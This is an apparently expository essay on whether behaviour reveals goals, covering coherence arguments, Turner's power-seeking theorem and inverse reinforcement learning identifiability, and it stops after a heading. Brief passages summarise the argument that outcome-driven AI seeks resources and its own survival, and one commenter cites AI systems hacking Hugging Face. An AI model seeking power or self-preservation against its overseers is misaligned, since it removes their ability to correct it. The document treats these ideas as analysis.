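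A money-pump argument for completeness can fail. Suppose a buyer has no preference between a fast supplier and a careful one, and still has none when the fast one offers a one-cent discount. The two can't be equal in value, because then the buyer would prefer the discounted one. A trader might get the buyer to swap the discounted fast contract for the careful one, and then the careful one for the fast contract at full price, leaving the buyer a cent worse off. But the buyer will refuse the second swap if it follows the rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. This trader then can't exploit the buyer, even though no utility function over contracts represents its preferences. Because the rule requires memory, the buyer could be described as maximizing a utility function over histories, but so could every agent.

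### Better descriptions and pressure towards coherence

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic in a 2019 reply and proposed a stricter test, under which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer. A chess program passes because it is usually easier to predict its moves by asking what one would do to win than by tracing its calculations. The twitching robot fails because a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts it perfectly, while a program that models the whole world and then finds that twitching is optimal would be longer and no more accurate. Numerical measures of goal-directedness use similar ideas.

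On this test, the parts buyer's record isn't evidence of a goal, since "place the usual order" is about as short as a description can be. The test excludes made-up rewards because they save nothing over describing the behavior directly. But its result can depend on who is predicting. Shah objected that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that they want things, even though those laptops aren't going to take over the world. Fernandez's version, which uses the length of the shortest program, partly avoids this because changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. It still classifies agents one at a time, so it can't establish how many future AI systems would pass.

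Grace argues, in a piece published by AI Impacts in 2021, that even if coherence excludes no behavior, it might make some behavior much more common. She also points out that being able to describe an agent's actions as coherent doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because that depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. Some utility function fits this sequence, perhaps one that values agreeing to offers. But if the program actually wants a membership, better terms and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason by its own standards to change, and its makers and users have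 reasons to change it. Coherent agents might also outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it started. A creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it wanted, so it will also look more goal-directed. This argument seems plausible for an agent that already cares about things like money or clicks, but it gives no reason to expect the twitching robot to change if nothing inside the robot conflicts with the twitching. Grace says the same about creatures without anything like preferences. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

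*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alex Turner and colleagues, 2021) makes the appeal to probability exact by drawing the reward at random. Suppose one door leads to a single final state, where the agent stays, and another leads to a choice among three. If the four final states get independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, the best one is behind the second door with probability 3/4, and a sufficiently patient agent will choose that door. Twitching is still optimal for some rewards, but for most rewards the optimal policy keeps options open. The result depends on how the rewards are drawn, and neither designers nor training procedures draw them independently at random.

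### Where a concern for outcomes comes from

The dispute resumed in 2026, in the comments under Shah's post. One commenter argued that preferences over histories are irrelevant because training would remove them. Reinforcement learning usually grades an AI system on later outcomes, so a system that trades in circles or wastes energy running in circles gets lower grades. Natural selection acted on animals in a similar way. The commenter cited the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argued that AI systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

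A second commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts, first that the agent cares about outcomes, and second that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and its own survival. The commenter said that training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, and that developers increasingly train AI this way, for instance by rewarding answers that a program can check. But this is an extra premise, and the argument needs it. The commenter strongly expected future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, so the two disagreed less about AI than about what the original argument had established.

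Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists three reasons why someone might expect an AI to ruthlessly pursue outcomes. He calls them the external competition argument, the internal competition argument and the training argument, and he thinks all three point in the right direction. None of them follows from the axioms of expected utility.

Suppose the parts buyer's makers train it by trial and error and grade it each evening on the usable parts in the storeroom, minus what it has spent. A buyer that pays three cents to go round in a circle scores lower than one that doesn't, so training will tend to eliminate the habit. Now compare a buyer that wants 100 parts with one that simply likes choosing plan B. If plan B always delivers 100 parts during training, the two get identical grades, and the grades give no reason to favor one over the other. An odd preference can therefore survive training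 if it doesn't lower the buyer's grades there, and it may start to matter when the supplier goes bankrupt.

Physical limits also restrict how odd an agent's preferences can be. With three possible plans each day, there are more possible records after 170 days than atoms in the observable universe, so no real agent can store a separate action for each. That excludes most of the policies covered by the unrestricted construction, but it doesn't exclude every policy without a goal. For example, a robot that twitches whenever a random number generator triggers it needs little storage.

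Shah's conclusion needs only the mathematical premise that utilities may depend on whole histories, and it doesn't imply anything about which agents people will build. His critics need a premise about the agent. Grace assumes that the agent already has preferences about ordinary things and some way to resolve conflicts among them, which concerns what is inside the agent. The first commenter of 2026 assumes that grading outcomes produces an agent that cares about outcomes, which concerns training and how its effects carry over to new situations. Someone who has only the parts buyer's orders can't tell whether either premise is true. A longer list of the same orders wouldn't help, but the buyer's code or the grades it got in training might.

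## If an agent is known to be optimal, what does its behavior reveal about its reward?

Suppose someone reads the parts buyer's code and finds that it computes the value of every plan and carries out the best one, but the reward is in a file they can't open. They also know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and what the buyer does in every state. This is close to the easiest case of inverse reinforcement learning, but the observer is still left with a set of possible rewards. The size of that set depends largely on whether the agent always picks the best action or only usually does.

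### Rewards that depend only on the state

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the first exact answer, for rewards R(s) that depend only on the agent's current state. Under such a reward, actions matter only for the states they lead to. A policy is therefore optimal if, in every state, its action leads to next states with at least as high an average value as any other action would.

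To write this as a formula, put the states in a fixed order and let R be the column of their rewards. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of each next state when the agent follows its policy, and let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a, which means

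(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inequality has one row for each state and must hold in every row. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the Bellman equation in a few lines. The inverse matrix's entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted.

As an example, take the factory's storeroom, which is either stocked or empty each morning. If the buyer orders, the storeroom will be stocked the next morning, and if it waits, the storeroom will be empty. The buyer always orders, and the discount factor is 0.9. From a stocked storeroom, it can expect 10 stocked mornings, counted with discounting, and no empty ones. From an empty storeroom, it can expect 9 stocked mornings and 1 empty one. This gives

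V(stocked) = 10 R(stocked) and V(empty) = 9 R(stocked) + R(empty).

Ordering leads to the stocked state and waiting leads to the empty one, so the policy is optimal if V(stocked) ≥ V(empty). This simplifies to R(stocked) ≥ R(empty), and the observer learns nothing else. The rewards for stocked and empty could be 1 and 0, 1 and 0.99, or 1 and −1,000.

For other policies, the condition is much stricter. If the buyer orders only when the storeroom is empty, the same calculation requires R(stocked) = R(empty), so the policy is optimal only for a constant reward. A sensible buyer would order this way, but usually because orders cost money, and a reward that depends only on the state can't include that cost.

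The inequality is linear in R, so if two rewards satisfy it, their sum does too, and so does any positive multiple of either. Ng and Russell could therefore use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, to pick one reward from the set. For each state, they take the smallest entry of the left-hand side over the alternative actions. This margin measures how much better the policy's action is than the best alternative. They maximize the sum of these margins minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. They also cap the size of each reward, because otherwise doubling the reward would always double the margin. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, another set of lecture slides, asks for a reward that is both simple, which the penalty favors, and robust, which the margin favors.

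For the buyer that always orders, the margin is R(stocked) − R(empty) in both states. If the cap is 1 and λ is below 2, the program returns R(stocked) = 1 and R(empty) = −1. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. A buyer whose true rewards were 1 and 0.99 would behave the same way, so the program would return the same results. The returned values therefore come from the cap and λ, which the analyst chose.

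### Changes to the reward that don't affect behavior

An alternative to listing the rewards that fit a policy is to start from the true reward and ask which changes to it would be undetectable from the agent's behavior. The simplest such change is to multiply the reward by a positive number. This multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

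R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the storeroom buyer gets 1 for each morning that starts with stock and 0 for each that starts without. We call this the stock reward. Shaping it with Φ(stocked) = 10 and Φ(empty) = 0 gives the refill reward.

| Storeroom today and tomorrow | Stock reward | Refill reward |
|---|---|---|
| stocked, then stocked | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| stocked, then empty | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
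| empty, then stocked | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| empty, then empty | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

The stock reward suggests a buyer that wants to have parts, while the refill reward suggests one that doesn't care about having parts but wants to fill an empty storeroom and avoid letting a full one run out. Yet if the storeroom starts stocked, always ordering earns a return 9 higher than never ordering under both rewards. The returns are 10 and 1 under the stock reward, and 0 and −9 under the refill reward.

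They agree because the potentials cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, and discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the returns of all policies from a given state by the same amount.

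The cancellation requires both halves of the formula. If a designer added the bonus of 9 for refilling to the stock reward but left out the penalty for running out, the buyer could collect the bonus repeatedly. Always ordering would still be worth 10 from a stocked storeroom, but emptying and refilling it on alternate days would be worth about 48.

Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and, as Skalse and Abate recount, proved that it preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every step. Adding a constant is sure to preserve optimal policies only if the task never ends. If it can end, an extra 1 per step may give the agent a reason to keep going. For such tasks, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial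 Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be 0 in the final states, which rules out the constant shift.

The same researchers defined a third change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible next states without changing its average. Suppose a buyer's order arrives on time with probability 0.9 and late with probability 0.1. The average reward is 1 if the buyer gets 1 either way, if it gets 2 for on-time delivery and −8 for late delivery, or if it gets 0 for on-time delivery and 10 for late delivery. The buyer places the same order under all three, so an observer can't tell whether it dislikes late deliveries, prefers them or doesn't care. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that can't happen. Writing the reward as R(s, a) hides this ambiguity because it gives only the average over next states.

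### Optimal and soft-optimal policies

If the agent is soft-optimal and the observer knows the size σ of its randomness bonus, shaping and redistribution are the only changes that go unnoticed. The softmax formula from earlier can be rearranged to show this. It implies that σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

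The observer knows everything on the right except V. Any choice of V gives a reward that produces the observed policy. Two rewards that produce this policy can differ only in their V, so they differ by a potential shaping. Setting V = 0 gives the log-policy reward, which is therefore the agent's true reward shaped with the agent's own values as the potential.

Cao and colleagues proved this for rewards that depend on the state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues extended it to rewards that also depend on the next state, which makes redistribution possible. They proved the same result for Boltzmann-rational agents. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities also reveal how much worse each action is than the best one.

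Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. An observer of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent therefore learns the full ranking, including policies that choose at random. This holds even if σ is unknown, because doubling both σ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, and doubling the reward doesn't affect the ranking.

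A strictly optimal policy reveals much less. Every reward that makes a policy the only optimal one has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − g(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state, and the shortfall g(s, a) is 0 for the policy's own action and any positive number for the others. In the earlier model with ten states and three actions, a soft-optimal policy reveals two differences between actions in each state, which leaves only ten of the reward's 30 numbers free, one value per state. An optimal policy leaves all 30 free, ten values and 20 shortfalls, and reveals only that the shortfalls are positive.

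Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal policy generally doesn't determine how the other policies rank. It always does only in environments with a single state and two actions. There, seeing the agent choose B over A reveals the full ranking, because a policy is better the more often it picks B. With a third action, the observer doesn't know which of the two rejected actions is worse, and with a second state, the observer doesn't know in which state a mistake is worse. For example, we may know that a buyer should order bolts on Mondays and nuts on Tuesdays without knowing whether the wrong order would be worse on Monday or on Tuesday.

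| What the observer knows | How the candidate rewards can differ | Does this settle the ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's Q-values | Redistribution | Yes |
| Its soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, and σ | Redistribution and shaping | Yes |
| All of its optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Rarely |
| One optimal policy | The same, and other actions may be equally good | Rarely |

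The last two rows differ because of ties. An agent that is indifferent between two actions may always take the same one, and then the observer can't tell that the other is just as good.

Knowing all the optimal actions is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. But Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms don't always find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. A new buyer trained on an inferred reward will probably make some mistakes, and the ranking determines which ones training penalizes most.

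### What the parts buyer's mistakes reveal

Suppose the parts buyer is a maximizer and always picks B. Treat every morning as the same state, so that each plan leads back to where the buyer started and the plans differ only in their immediate rewards. The observer then learns that the reward for B is at least as high as those for A and C. Both of these rewards fit:

- A 0, B 1, C −100
- A 0, B 1, C 0.99

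Under one of these rewards, ordering 10,000 parts is a disaster, and under the other it is almost as good as the ordinary order. Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are by removing everything that shaping and redistribution can change, scaling what is left to length 1, and taking half the distance between the results. The measure is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it is at most 1. For these two rewards it is about 0.86, even though we could not tell them apart from any number of mornings with plan B.

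Now suppose the buyer is soft-optimal with σ = 1, and picks A on 4% of mornings, B on 95% and C on 1%. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, called the log-odds, equals the difference between the two rewards:

R(B) − R(C) = log(0.95/0.01) = 4.55

R(B) − R(A) = log(0.95/0.04) = 3.17

If we set the reward for A to 0, B is worth 3.17 and C is worth −1.39. This excludes both of the rewards above. With C at −100, a soft-optimal buyer would almost never choose C, and with C at 0.99, the buyer would choose it almost as often as B. Both rewards would be excluded even if we didn't know σ, because the gap between B and C is 1.44 times the gap between B and A for any σ. That ratio would be 101 with C at −100 and 0.01 with C at 0.99.

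So the buyer that sometimes errs reveals more than the one that never does, because how often it picks each worse option shows how much worse it considers that option. Skalse and colleagues found the same effect when a person compares pairs of behaviors and says which is better, a common way to train AI systems. Comparisons by a person who never errs reveal only an order, such as B over A over C. But if the person errs more often when the options are closer in value, following the softmax formula, the error rates also reveal the sizes of the differences.

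When outcomes are uncertain, knowing how a reward function ranks the plans isn't enough to determine the best choice. Suppose a new supplier offers a gamble with equal chances of B and C. Rewards of 0 for A (ordering nothing), 3.17 for B and −1.39 for C rank the three plans in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and −100. With the first set of rewards, the gamble is worth 0.89 on average, so the buyer should prefer it to ordering nothing. With the second, it is worth −49.5 on average, so the buyer should prefer to order nothing.

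These results assume unlimited data. In practice, the most informative choices are the rarest. A buyer that picks C 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of never picking it in 100 mornings. The observer would then estimate its probability as zero, and the gap between B and C as infinite. After 1,000 mornings, with about ten orders of C, the estimate of 4.55 would still have a margin of error of about 0.6.

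The calculation also assumes that the buyer's mistakes follow the softmax formula. Suppose the buyer always intends to choose B but sometimes presses the wrong key, and the key for A is closer to the key for B than the key for C is. The buyer could then produce the same percentages while considering C almost as good as B, because the log-odds would reflect the positions of the keys instead of the values of the options.

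### How economists settle on one reward

Economists found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which have the same equations as soft-optimal IRL. John Rust discussed the problem in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the formal result in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates it in machine learning terms. Given the same transition probabilities and discount factor, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a potential that depends on the state. This is the same as the theorem for soft-optimal policies, which Cao and colleagues proved almost two decades after Magnac and Thesmar.

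Economists usually want a single estimate, so they add a convention that fixes the potential. They choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and set its reward to zero or another known amount. According to Kang, the anchor in Rust's bus-engine study is replacing the engine, and the analyst supplies the cost of a new one. Once the anchor's reward is fixed, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards.

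In the storeroom example, suppose a soft-optimal buyer with σ = 1 orders on 95% of mornings, whether the storeroom is stocked or empty. Let waiting be the anchor, with a reward of 0.

1. The log-odds of ordering against waiting are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so Q(order) is 2.94 higher than Q(wait) in both states.
2. The softmax formula for the anchor gives V(s) = Q(s, wait) − log 0.05. Since waiting earns nothing and leads to an empty storeroom, Q(s, wait) = 0.9 V(empty). Together these give V(s) = 0.9 V(empty) + 3.00, and the only solution is V = 30 in both states.
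3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q gives the reward for ordering, which is 2.94 in both states.

The result is a buyer that gets 2.94 for every order and nothing for having parts.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because some reward of this form fits any soft-optimal behavior. For the same reason, the behavior can't show whether the anchor is right. For example, a buyer that dislikes waiting would leave the same record as one that likes ordering.

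Alternatively, we could assume, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. Ordering and waiting then differ only in whether the storeroom is stocked tomorrow. The buyer has the same options in both states, so a stocked morning is worth R(stocked) − R(empty) more than an empty one. Discounted by one day, this difference must equal 2.94, so R(stocked) − R(empty) = 2.94/0.9 = 3.27. When the same buyer always ordered, we could infer only which reward was larger, but here we can also infer the size of the difference.

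Unlike the anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. It implies that the buyer orders equally often whether the storeroom is stocked or empty. If the buyer ordered on 95% of empty mornings but only 60% of stocked ones, no reward that depends only on the state would fit. The assumption also doesn't always determine the reward. According to Kang, it determines the reward up to a constant only if the transition probabilities rule out every non-constant potential that would turn one state-only reward into another.

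Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. In adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a second agent, while that agent learns to imitate the expert. The classifier scores each transition with a formula that has separate terms for the reward and the potential. Kang shows that if training works perfectly, the score converges to the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists could already estimate directly from the data. Splitting the score into a reward and a potential requires further conditions, including that transitions are deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state.

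The storeroom buyer therefore has at least two possible rewards, 2.94 for each order or 3.27 for each stocked morning. It orders on 95% of mornings under either one. The two rewards would lead to different behavior if orders stopped filling the storeroom, as in the example of the bankrupt supplier.

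## Does watching the agent in more environments settle its reward?

Suppose the storeroom buyer's supplier goes bankrupt, so the storeroom will be empty tomorrow whatever the buyer does, and the buyer knows this. If its reward is 2.94 for each order, it will still order on 95% of mornings. If its reward is 3.27 for each stocked morning, ordering no longer affects its reward, and a soft-optimal buyer will order half the time. After watching for a few weeks, we could tell which of the two rewards is wrong.

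### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who picks an environment, watches an optimal agent act in it, and then picks another. They assume the reward depends only on the state and distinguish two kinds of ambiguity.

Representational ambiguity comes from the units in which we write the reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. No experiment can distinguish the two lists, and there is no need to distinguish them. Experimental ambiguity, which does matter, remains when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environment but not in the ones tried so far.

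Each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities of the form Ng and Russell derived for a single environment. The true reward must satisfy all of them, so a new environment can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never enlarge it. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to remove the experimental ambiguity.

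The parts buyer helps show why so few are enough. Suppose it is a maximizer whose reward depends only on how many parts arrive. It always picks B, so 100 parts is its best result, and we can assign that result a reward of 1. The experimenter first withdraws plan B. If the buyer now picks C over A, ordering nothing is its worst result, and we can assign that a reward of 0. The reward for 10,000 parts is then somewhere between 0 and 1. To find it, the experimenter offers a choice between 10,000 parts for certain and a coin flip between 100 parts and none. If the buyer takes the 10,000 parts, the reward for that result is at least 0.5, and the next lottery gives a 75% chance of 100 parts. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices determine the reward to within a thousandth.

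Experimenters can rarely build whatever environment they like. A company testing a driver, for example, can use only roads that exist. Amin and Singh show that when the list of environments is fixed, choosing the one expected to give the most information at each step works nearly as well as possible.

Two limits remain even if the experimenter can choose any environment. First, no experiment can rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh require a correct answer only when the true reward isn't constant. Second, if the reward may depend on the action, the experimenter can rule out the indicator reward only when the agent changes its policy in some environment.

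### Two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities

For soft-optimal agents, two environments are often enough, even if the reward depends on both the state and the action. The storeroom buyer shows how the second environment removes the unknown potential. Every reward that fits its 95% consists, apart from a constant, of some amount x for each order and some amount y for each stocked morning. An order brings x today and a stocked storeroom tomorrow, so the log-odds of ordering are

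x + 0.9y = 2.944.

We can choose y freely and adjust x to match, and y is the potential that a single environment does not determine. For three such buyers, all with σ = 1, the table gives the share of mornings on which each one orders.

| Reward | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9, supplier bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 per order | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.47 per order and 1.64 per stocked morning | 95% | 91% | 81% |
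| 3.27 per stocked morning | 95% | 84% | 50% |

Suppose we also observe the buyer with a discount factor of 0.5, and it orders on 83.7% of mornings. The log-odds are 1.635, which gives a second equation, x + 0.5y = 1.635. Subtracting it from the first leaves 0.4y = 1.309, so y = 3.27 and x = 0, which means the buyer gets its reward for stock.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that observing a soft-optimal agent in two environments can determine its reward up to a constant. In each environment, the policy determines the reward once we know the value of every state. With n states and two environments, that leaves 2n unknown values. Both sets of values must give the same reward, which supplies one equation for each state-action pair. If the environments differ enough, these equations leave only the constant undetermined. The observer knows σ, which fixes the reward's scale.

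Cao and colleagues define "differ enough" exactly, but in a form that is hard to check. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, gives a version that can be computed. They write the equations as a matrix, and the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. A similar test works for three or more environments.

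Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a randomly generated environment with ten states and five actions, and gave their algorithm the exact soft-optimal policy. With a single discount factor of 0.95, the algorithm found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

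Those two discount factors are far apart, which limits how much errors are magnified. In the storeroom example we divided by 0.4, the difference between the discount factors, so an error of 0.1 in the log-odds becomes an error of 0.25 in y. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, we would divide by 0.01, and the same error would become 10. Estimated transition probabilities cause a related problem, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix and make two useless environments pass the test.

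Changing the transition probabilities also works only under a restriction on the reward. Consider a buyer that gets 2.94 for each delivery rather than each order. After the bankruptcy it has no reason to order, so it orders half the time, like the buyer that gets 3.27 for each stocked morning. These two rewards differ by potential shaping, so no bankruptcy or new supplier would distinguish them. A discount factor of 0.5 would, because the buyer rewarded for deliveries would order on 95% of mornings and the one rewarded for stocked mornings on 84%. Cao and colleagues rule out the delivery reward by requiring the reward to depend only on the current state and action.

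### When more environments don't help

Two discount factors can fail if the agent has too little influence over where it goes next. Suppose deliveries take a day longer and the factory uses up its stock every day. After an order, the parts are in transit the next morning, when the buyer can do nothing, and in the storeroom the morning after. Now change the buyer's reward by adding 0.45 for each order, subtracting 1.4 for each morning in transit and adding 1 for each stocked morning. Every order brings all three in turn, so the change in its value is

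0.45 − 1.4γ + γ² = (γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.9).

This is zero at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, so we would not detect the change by watching the buyer under those two. Watching the buyer under a third discount factor would reveal it.

Together, the results of Rolland and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues give a rule for environments without chance. Call two states linked if the agent can, from some state, choose which of them comes next. Watching the agent under two different discount factors settles its reward if and only if a chain of links connects all the states. In the original storeroom, the buyer chooses every day between "stocked" and "empty", so those states are linked. With the slower deliveries, it chooses between "in transit" and "empty", so "stocked" is linked to neither. The rule applies to finite sets of states. For a controller with linear dynamics, a quadratic reward and bell-shaped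 noise, Cao and colleagues find that two discount factors always suffice.

Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments we watch the agent in. Suppose the buyer's reward includes an amount that depends on the price of steel, which the buyer can't influence. This amount adds the same total to the return of every policy, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine the reward if the state includes a variable the agent can't influence, even if that variable behaves differently in each environment and affects everything else in it. They point out that such variables are common, and give weather, customer demand and stock prices as examples.

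This gap is harmless as long as the buyer can't affect the price of steel. But a buyer with a large enough budget could move the price, and then the hidden part of its reward would start to affect its behavior. Nobody could have learned from its smaller orders whether it would try to push the price up or down.

### Deadlines and simpler rewards

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the storeroom closes for good on Friday evening, and any leftover stock is worth nothing. On Friday morning an order can bring only its own reward, so the log-odds of ordering equal x. On Thursday morning they equal x + 0.9y. Watching the agent on both mornings, over many repetitions of the same week, therefore determines x and y.

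Kuno Kim and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for environments without chance. Cao and colleagues extended their result to environments with chance and to a known reward at the deadline. Both analyses assume that the reward stays the same until the deadline and that the agent can reach every state from its starting point in exactly the same number of steps. The second assumption fails if bolt days and nut days alternate, because no single number of steps can lead to both. We could then add 0.9 to the reward on every bolt day and subtract 1 on every nut day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the addition on each bolt day would cancel the subtraction on the next nut day.

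If the reward may change during the task, we can't infer the reward at one time from the agent's choices at another, and the ambiguity comes back at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by looking for a reward that fits the policy exactly and changes as few times as possible.

Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each period of constant reward as far back as possible. Suppose the log-odds of ordering are 1 on Friday, 1.9 on Thursday and Wednesday, and 3 on Tuesday and Monday. A constant reward of x = 1 and y = 1 fits the last three days, but it predicts 1.9 for Tuesday instead of 3. The reward must therefore have changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the algorithm starts a new period there. Shehab and colleagues prove that this method always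 gives the smallest number of changes and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

They also consider preferring rewards that combine as few features as possible, where a feature might be the number of orders or the amount of stock. Finding such rewards is harder, so they use an easier approximation. When the analyst knows the features in advance, the reward is easier to identify if there are fewer of them, as Rolland and colleagues also found. For example, leaving the price of steel off the list removes the ambiguity about how the reward depends on it.

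These preferences narrow the possible rewards to one, or at least to a shorter list, without another environment. But a buyer whose reward changed every morning could have produced the same five log-odds. Shehab and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor and the idea that real tasks tend to have stable rewards. That seems reasonable for many tasks, though we can't confirm it from the buyer's orders.

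### Situations the agent never reaches

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent does in every state. In practice the observer learns this by watching, and can't watch the agent in a situation that never arises. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show what this implies for a soft-optimal agent with a fixed starting point and fixed transition probabilities. The agent's behavior determines its reward only up to potential shaping and any change to the rewards of state-action pairs it never reaches.

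If the buyer's storeroom is on a hill and can't flood, the buyer's orders would be the same whether its reward for a flooded morning were −1,000, 0 or 1,000. If the factory moves the storeroom to a river bank, the observer has no basis for predicting whether the buyer will pay for sandbags or try to break the dam.

A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so it misses only the state-action pairs that it can't reach given its starting point and the transition probabilities. A strict maximizer misses many more. The parts buyer could carry out plan C on any morning, but it never does, so we never see how it would act with 10,000 parts in the storeroom.

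More data from the same environment doesn't fill these gaps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error of the estimated reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They don't need to assume that the demonstrations cover every state, because they weight each error by its effect on the agent's behavior, and errors about floods on a hilltop get a weight of zero. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound on the errors that affect behavior but doesn't reduce the others. A second environment helps with those only if it puts the agent in the missing situations.

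### Using a learned reward somewhere new

People often infer a reward to predict behavior under conditions nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data offered little direct evidence about what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. They predicted that lowering the car tax and raising the fuel tax would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

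Skalse and Abate show that a reward can rank all policies correctly in the environment where it was learned and still rank them wrongly if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

With 90% of orders on time, as before, a reward of 1 for every delivery has the same average as a reward of 2 for an on-time delivery and −8 for a late one. If traffic gets worse and only half the orders arrive on time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages −3, so a buyer with the second reward would stop ordering if waiting is worth 0. A reward of 251.25 for on-time delivery and −2,251.25 for late delivery also averages 1 under the old probabilities but −1,000 under the new ones. Whenever the probabilities for an action change, we can find next-state rewards that have any average we choose before the change and any other average after it.

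Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each stocked morning, while another gives 90 whenever the storeroom will be stocked tomorrow and subtracts 99 on each stocked morning. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordering is worth 0.9 more than waiting under both rewards, since 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95, ordering is worth 0.95 more than waiting under the first reward but 4.05 less under the second. If someone learned the second reward from a buyer that always orders, then used it to train a slightly more patient buyer, the new buyer would never order.

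An observer doesn't have to determine a reward fully to use it safely in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a condition on three environments under which any reward that fits the agent's behavior in the first two also yields an optimal policy in the third. For example, an observer can be completely wrong about the part of the reward that concerns the price of steel and still train a good buyer for any factory too small to affect that price. The observer has to know the third environment's transition probabilities beforehand to apply the condition, so can't use it to show that a reward is safe in environments that nobody has described yet.

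### A known planner and a constant reward

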